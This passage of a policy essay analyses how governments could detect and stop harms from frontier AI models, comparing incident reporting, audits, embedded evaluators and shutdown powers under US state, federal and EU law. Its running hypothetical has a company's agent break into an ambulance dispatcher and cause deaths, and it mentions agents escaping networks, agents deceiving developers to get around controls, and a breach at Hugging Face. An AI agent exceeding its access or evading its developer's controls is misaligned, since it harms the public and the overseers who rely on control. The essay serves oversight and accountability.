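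Running Qwen on American computers can keep customers' data from Alibaba, but it can't rule out hidden flaws or biases that ordinary tests miss. Requiring software sellers to name the model their product uses would help a bank or water company decide whether to accept that risk. It would also help officials find affected products quickly if someone discovered a flaw.

Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen recommend keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open models. These measures could reduce American dependence on China, but they would do little against crime, because federal contracting rules wouldn't affect a thief and an equally capable American open model would be just as useful to him.

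The danger from crime is growing. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China cite a September finding by an American developer that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attack programs by itself. It did so about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu is on the US Entity List, which restricts what Americans may export to it but does not stop anyone from downloading its open-weight models.

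Withholding Mythos Preview still gave defenders a head start of several months. An agreement among the few countries whose companies can train such models might give them more time than any national law. But others can copy some of a model's abilities even when it is only hosted. According to the committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and reproduce the models' capabilities.

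### Controls that work whichever model a criminal uses

Making a virus from a genetic sequence requires DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare orders with a list of dangerous sequences. Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised test orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The screening software itself can be good if its makers update it. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign 72 dangerous proteins on a computer and found that screening programs missed many of the new versions. After their makers updated them, the programs caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work.

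The bigger weakness is that a buyer refused by one supplier can try another. If each of ten suppliers has an independent 90% chance of stopping a dangerous order, the chance that all ten stop it is only about 35%. Governments would need to require suppliers to screen orders and warn one another about those they refuse. Since the attacker may buy from abroad, one country's rule would not be enough.

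Patching, or repairing software flaws, works very well against known flaws if people install the patches. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted at least a third of NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services in England, two months after Microsoft issued a patch that would have protected them. Deadlines may help. Since 2021 the US cybersecurity agency has listed flaws that attackers are already using and set deadlines for federal agencies to repair them. The security firm Bitsight found in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to repair listed flaws and 621 days to repair others. Some of that difference must be because the listed flaws are the most alarming ones, and 174 days is still far too slow when a free model can write the attack. Patching also doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords.

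The record on payments is mixed. In 2020, the largest British banks began checking that the name a customer types matches the recipient's account. Losses from scams in which victims send the money themselves still rose from about £421 million that year to £583 million in 2021, according to the trade body UK Finance, perhaps because a persuasive caller can convince a victim to ignore a warning. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so both now have a financial reason to stop suspicious transfers.

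Speed matters too. In 2024 the FBI asked banks to stop transfers in 3,020 fraud cases, and the banks froze $562 million of the $848 million at risk. That is 66% of the money in those cases, but little more than 3% of the internet crime losses Americans reported that year. Many victims report the fraud too late, or pay in ways that a bank can't reverse. A rule that delayed large first-time payments would give victims longer to notice, but it would also hold up honest house buyers.

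None of these controls would protect the woman in Leeds if her colleague downloaded the altered model and ran it at home for free. She would have to rely on the criminal law against making the image, and on websites to remove it if he posted it.

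## How would a government find violations and stop them?

Banks can spot suspicious transfers and DNA suppliers can spot suspicious orders, but much of what goes wrong with a frontier model happens on its developer's own computers. Officials usually learn of it only if the developer or an employee tells them, or if someone has the right to inspect what happens there.

### One incident under four laws

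Suppose Larch, a San Francisco company with yearly revenue of $2 billion, sells a frontier model in America and Europe. In March 2027 it sets one of its own agents, running on that model, to collect public traffic data. The agent breaks into an ambulance dispatcher's computers to get more data and crashes them. The dispatcher serves towns in California, New York, Illinois and Belgium. For two hours ambulances arrive late, and one patient dies in each of the three states and one in Belgium. Larch's staff discover the break-in at 9 a.m. on Monday.

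Under California's SB 53, Larch has 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the agent still put lives in imminent danger, Larch would have 24 hours to alert an authority that could respond, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act gives it 72 hours to report. The EU's AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the voluntary code of practice for the most capable models sets the deadline at five days for a serious cyberattack and ten for a death.

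Illinois's SB 315 also requires incident reports, but its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers. It is the first state law to require one, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the think tank AEI, describes them as built around transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for finding and reducing catastrophic risks.

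| Law | Status in December 2026 | Larch's report | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Power to halt the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | That office and the attorney general | $1 million per violation | None in the Act |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force (1 January 2027) | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | That office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the Act |
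| Illinois SB 315 | Not yet in force (start of 2027, with audits from 2028) | To the state | An independent auditor every year, and the state | Civil penalties | None in the Act |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | To the European Commission's AI Office, within five days under the code | The Commission, which can demand documents and test the model itself | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |

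California's largest fine for a single violation equals about four and a half hours of Larch's revenue, and the European maximum, about $60 million, equals eleven days.

The difference affects whether Larch reports. Suppose that reporting would cost it $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and that if it keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that the truth comes out and it pays the $20 million plus a fine. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost of silence is 0.3 × $21 million, or $6.3 million, which is much cheaper than reporting. With a $60 million fine, it is 0.3 × $80 million, or $24 million, so Larch does better to report. A $1 million fine would be enough only if the chance of exposure were above 95%. Prosecutors might find several violations in one cover-up, but a state with small fines still depends heavily on ways of finding violations other than company reports.

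### What a company has to report

Now suppose the ambulances are late but every patient survives. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, points out that the state laws generally require actual harm before an event counts as a critical safety incident. In California, loss of control over a frontier model counts only if it causes death or injury. Larch would otherwise have to report this incident only if the agent had deceived the company to get around its controls, in a way that indicated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar breach could go unreported under these laws.

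The July text of the House of Representatives' pending *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count any loss of control over a frontier model, or any theft of its weights, as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. This definition is better for learning about danger than one that requires harm, because a harmless escape can reveal the same weakness as a deadly one.

A wider definition brings in more reports that someone has to read. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to sort incident reports among the early choices that will shape California's oversight for years. The study supports the law's basic arrangement, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and officials check their claims. But it also concludes that California must do more to ensure the government learns enough about serious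 incidents.

Aviation offers one model for incident reporting. NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses since 1976, and the US aviation regulator generally does not fine a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation. An AI version could require a short notice whenever an AI system escapes a company's own network, and a full report only for serious cases. This would work better for honest mistakes than for cover-ups, and it would not catch escapes the company failed to notice. Companies have disclosed few of their known AI incidents to investors, so leniency for those that report may need to be combined with heavy fines for those that don't.

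### Employees who speak up

Even if Larch's managers keep quiet about a problem, an employee might report it. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the Act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

This protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover the person who notices Larch's break-in, who could be an engineer on the traffic product or a contractor. California's general whistleblower law protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a crime or other violation, but it helps less if the danger she reports doesn't break any law. She would have to know which law applied before she could tell whether it was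 safe to report.

The EU's whistleblower rules have covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. Even strong legal protection has limits. If only six people saw the agent's log, a manager can guess who sent it to the attorney general, and that person would have few other frontier developers to work for. Employees whose wealth is mostly company shares also have a financial reason to let someone else report first.

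Whistleblowers have still been useful. A September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), whose signatories included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, cited several whistleblowers' accounts as a reason for Congress to act. An official can learn from a tip which log to ask for, but the tip is of little use if the agency has no power to demand the log.

### Auditors

An auditor can find violations without a tip. Suppose Larch ran 1,000 agent tests in a year and its auditor examines a random 50. If agents escaped in ten of the tests, the auditor has about a 40% chance of finding at least one escape. If there was only one escape, the chance is 5%. Audits are therefore better at detecting repeated failures than a single disaster, and they work best when the auditor also sees every alarm and knows which tests went wrong.

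The result of an audit also depends on the standard the auditor uses. Under the July text of FRONTIER, a large developer would hire a third party every year to check whether it had complied with its own safety framework. A company with an undemanding framework could pass such an audit easily. To address this, the text would have the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the biggest developers would also be assessed on whether their precautions were adequate. This assessment would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

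Accountants have long been paid by the companies they inspect, and AI auditors could have the same conflict of interest. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors under Anthropic's draft bill to compete on offering "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest price, as Hashim reports. Evaluators could also certify themselves under that draft. FRONTIER's July text would require assessors of the biggest developers to get a licence, prove their independence from the AI industry and disclose their funding. An assessor would generally lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the fault and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give assessors a reason to inspect carefully, but it might also lead them to recommend every possible precaution to protect themselves.

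### Evaluators who work inside the company

An inspector who visited once a year would probably have missed what Larch's agent was doing, but one who worked in the building might have seen the alert. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

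OpenAI followed in November with agreements for embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication.

Both companies have good reasons for some redactions. A report on Larch's break-in might describe a flaw that the dispatcher had not yet repaired, or contain patients' details. But a sentence can be both confidential and embarrassing to the company, and the reader of a blacked-out page can't tell which reason led to the redaction. Sending the full report to a regulator would solve much of the problem. FRONTIER's July text would let the Commerce Department set standards for how developers justify their redactions.

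METR's staff are invited in under a contract and lack the legal powers that bank examiners have as public officials. Even with those powers, examiners can still fail to stop problems. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough about those they found.

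Resident evaluators can also become too comfortable with the company they evaluate. They eat with its engineers, depend on them for explanations and may later apply for jobs beside them. Rotating the evaluators and requiring a cooling-off period before they could join the company would help, though METR would lose people just as they had learned how the company's systems worked.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that legislation should require them at every company. If monitors were voluntary, the companies that most need them would probably be the least likely to invite them. ARI's letter similarly says that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

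### Who could block a model?

Suppose Larch's executives know about the deaths, blame the dispatcher's poor security and leave the agents running. California's attorney general can fine the company under SB 53, but to stop the agents he would have to persuade a judge under another law, as he is trying to do against OpenAI. Several pending federal proposals would create a power to stop such agents directly.

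| Proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who tests the models | How the government could block one |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, since revised | Independent evaluators | The Commerce Department could suspend it |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | Independent evaluators | A developer could not release it without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block its release, with emergency powers almost immediately |
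| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October, with revisions promised | Private evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court |

The main difference is who has the burden of proof. Under MONITOR, Senator Adam Schiff's licensing bill, the developer would need official approval before release, so doubt would work against the developer. Anthropic's draft would put the burden on the Commerce Department, which would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to either, as Hashim reports. Whoever has to prove the case will often lose when the evidence about a danger is as thin as it is for biological weapons.

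Larch's four deaths are far below the draft's threshold for a catastrophe, so officials would have to convince the judge that a later break-in could soon kill dozens of people. Acting under SAFE would be easier, although its sponsors also describe a limited power. Rep. Sara Jacobs said in November that the emergency authority was for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". MONITOR's approval requirement comes too early to help on its own, because a model that passed its tests in January can still break into a dispatcher in March.

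FRONTIER lies between MONITOR and Anthropic's draft. The newsletter Policy Gradients reports that the July version let the secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three in Congress, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. An official can suspend a model without such standards, but the company will know less in advance about how to avoid a suspension.

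SAFE goes furthest, as it would have government evaluators test models both before a company used them internally and before release. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as a power to forbid fully automated AI research. CAISI would need many more skilled testers for this work, and most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

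Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would let the government block the release of an AI model and let the company challenge the decision in court. The negotiators, including the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text and still disagreed over who should run the safety tests.

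### What the US government does now

The federal government has already stopped a release without any of these bills. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give officials access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly did not require licences. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Export controls let officials require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners, and nearly every large AI service has foreign customers.

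OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. A company that has seen officials take a competitor's products off the market will hesitate to decline a voluntary test.

This arrangement is fast, and it needed no new law. But a developer cannot look up what its model must do to pass. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders can't check whether officials favor companies that have pleased the president over those that have annoyed him. Hashim and colleagues observe that MONITOR would in effect turn current practice into law. That would at least give Congress the chance to write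 down the test.

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on safety that set out four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed deadlines with the administration's AI task force, which the director of national intelligence chairs. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have held a meeting of independent board members to review compliance.

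The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company that signs a contract on December 31 and receives its first audit in 2028 will have kept its promise. Still, an auditor hired under the accord could start a year before Illinois's first compulsory audits.

### Tests that never leave the building

Larch's agent ran on a model that was already on sale. If the model had been experimental, Larch might have argued that the EU's rules did not apply, because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market or into service. Some lawyers think this exemption covers tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, an October report by The Next Web.

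The exemption makes sense for a student who trains a small model on a laptop, but much less for a test that escapes, which can crash a dispatcher's computers whether or not the model is for sale. The Act does not exempt testing "in real world conditions", but lawmakers had planned trials in mind, and an escape is an accident. The Commission can also argue that duties for general-purpose models apply throughout a model's life, including training, if the developer intends to sell it. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Those cases could settle the question.

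California covers internal use more clearly. SB 53 applies once a developer has begun training a frontier model. Every three months, large developers must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries give the state the developers' own conclusions, which may differ from what an outsider would find. This gap in oversight will matter more as companies hand more of their research to AI, since a model that helps build its successor may do its most consequential work before any customer sees it. Ziosi and colleagues list fully automated AI research among the problems California still has to address.

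### Companies below the thresholds

If Larch earned $300 million a year instead of $2 billion, California would still require it to report the deaths, but the Act would provide no fine for failing to do so, because its civil penalty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Larch would also not have to publish a safety framework.

Gaps like this will matter more as dangerous models become cheaper to train, and the July text of FRONTIER would not let officials close them. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and officials could raise that number or the financial thresholds but not lower them. Letting officials adjust the thresholds in both directions would fit the evidence better.

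Most frontier laws also don't cover companies that build products on somebody else's model. This is reasonable for a bakery with a chatbot, but for a nudify app or a hiring program, officials have to rely on complaints, on the bans and discrimination laws that cover such products, and on agencies such as the FTC. These agencies need staff who can read a system's logs, whatever the size of the company that owns it.

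### Military and intelligence uses

The means of discovery described so far would have done little to help the children in Minab. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 and the July text of FRONTIER exclude "lawful activity" of the federal government from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If Larch's agent had been collecting data for an intelligence agency when it crashed the dispatcher, Larch's lawyers could at least have argued that the incident was not reportable.

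Military AI can be exempt from public rules and still be checked. War requires secrecy about targets and methods, and a state emergency office is not qualified to judge missile strikes. But a defence ministry could require the same tests, logs and incident reports, and send them to an inspector general and a legislative committee with security clearance. These bodies can see secret material but often lack engineers. They also depend on the executive's cooperation, and nine months after the Minab strike the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

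Companies that sell the same models to hospitals and armies complicate the military exemption. The AI Act still covers the civilian use of a system that serves both purposes. The harder case is when an army discovers a flaw and keeps it secret while hospitals continue to use the model.

### State and federal law

Larch has to file reports in three states and in Europe, with different deadlines and definitions. Its lawyers will be preparing these reports while its engineers are still trying to understand the break-in. A shared form would remove much of this burden. SB 53 already allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule, so Congress could create a single report without overriding any existing law.

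Some federal proposals would go further and override state laws, which lawyers call preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged an earlier draft of FRONTIER the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the bill would do more harm than good. The July version would override only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. None of the three main bills now in Congress would override stronger state laws. Anthropic's draft would override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Senate negotiators' bill would also override state AI laws.

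The case for a single national rule is strongest for model design, because a developer can't easily build a separate model for Illinois. It is weaker for reporting, and weakest if the federal rule has little content. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so Congress would have to pass another law to strengthen the rules. Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws.

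States are also moving ahead. On 18 November California published recommendations for state-set safety standards and an emergency shutdown power, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The recommendations are not law, but if California does set standards, most large developers will probably follow them everywhere, and people in other states will live under rules they had no vote on. Congress could address this by passing a law at least as strong.

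### Secrecy, capture and overreach

A state that can read developers' files and switch off their models has a great deal of power, and the files themselves are dangerous. Anyone who stole California's incident reports would learn how frontier models had escaped, and perhaps which weaknesses remained unrepaired. SB 53 therefore keeps the reports out of public records and has the state publish anonymous summaries from 2027. Secrecy is sensible for the technical details, but it also lets officials hide their mistakes. If the emergency office ignored Larch's report, the public might never know. An inspector who could see the full files, and publish how many reports the office had received and acted on, would reduce that risk with little harm to security.

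Officials who rely on the industry's experts may also come to see its interests as their own, which is known as regulatory capture. Since working on the Carnegie study, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has gone to OpenAI. These moves are not improper, and the emergency office needs such people, but an official who may soon want a job at Larch has a reason to be lenient with it. Paying public salaries that compete with the industry's would reduce this risk more than ethics forms would, and so would having several evaluators check one another's work.

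Officials could abuse the power to stop a model by using it to punish a company that refused a military contract or whose chatbot criticised the president. Hashim attributes the weakness of Anthropic's draft partly to the company's experience of a "capricious executive branch". The company's fear is understandable after June, but addressing it by requiring a court order before every intervention has serious drawbacks.

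Suppose a model brings the public $10 million of benefits a day and a judge needs 20 days to decide a case against it. If officials stop the model for those 20 days and it is safe, the public loses $200 million. If they leave it running and it is dangerous, it causes a $1 billion disaster in that time. Officials should then stop the model before the ruling if the chance that it is dangerous is above one in six. If the worst likely harm is only $50 million, they should do so only if that chance is above four in five.

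So a power to act before a judge has ruled is easier to justify for catastrophic risks than for ordinary ones. Even then, any such order could expire after a few weeks unless a court renewed it, and officials could be required to publish their reasons with only the dangerous details removed. The calculation depends on officials being honest about the chance of danger, so a judge should see the evidence soon after they act.

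Bureau of AI, a website on managing AI risk, adds practical questions: what evidence triggers a shutdown, who has the authority to order it, and whether anyone has tested the procedure. Larch may have customers who depend on its model to run a pharmacy or a power station, so suddenly stopping every copy could hurt people too. The company and its regulator would need to know beforehand which services could stop immediately and which would need time to switch to something else. They could find out by rehearsing a shutdown, as hospitals rehearse for power cuts.
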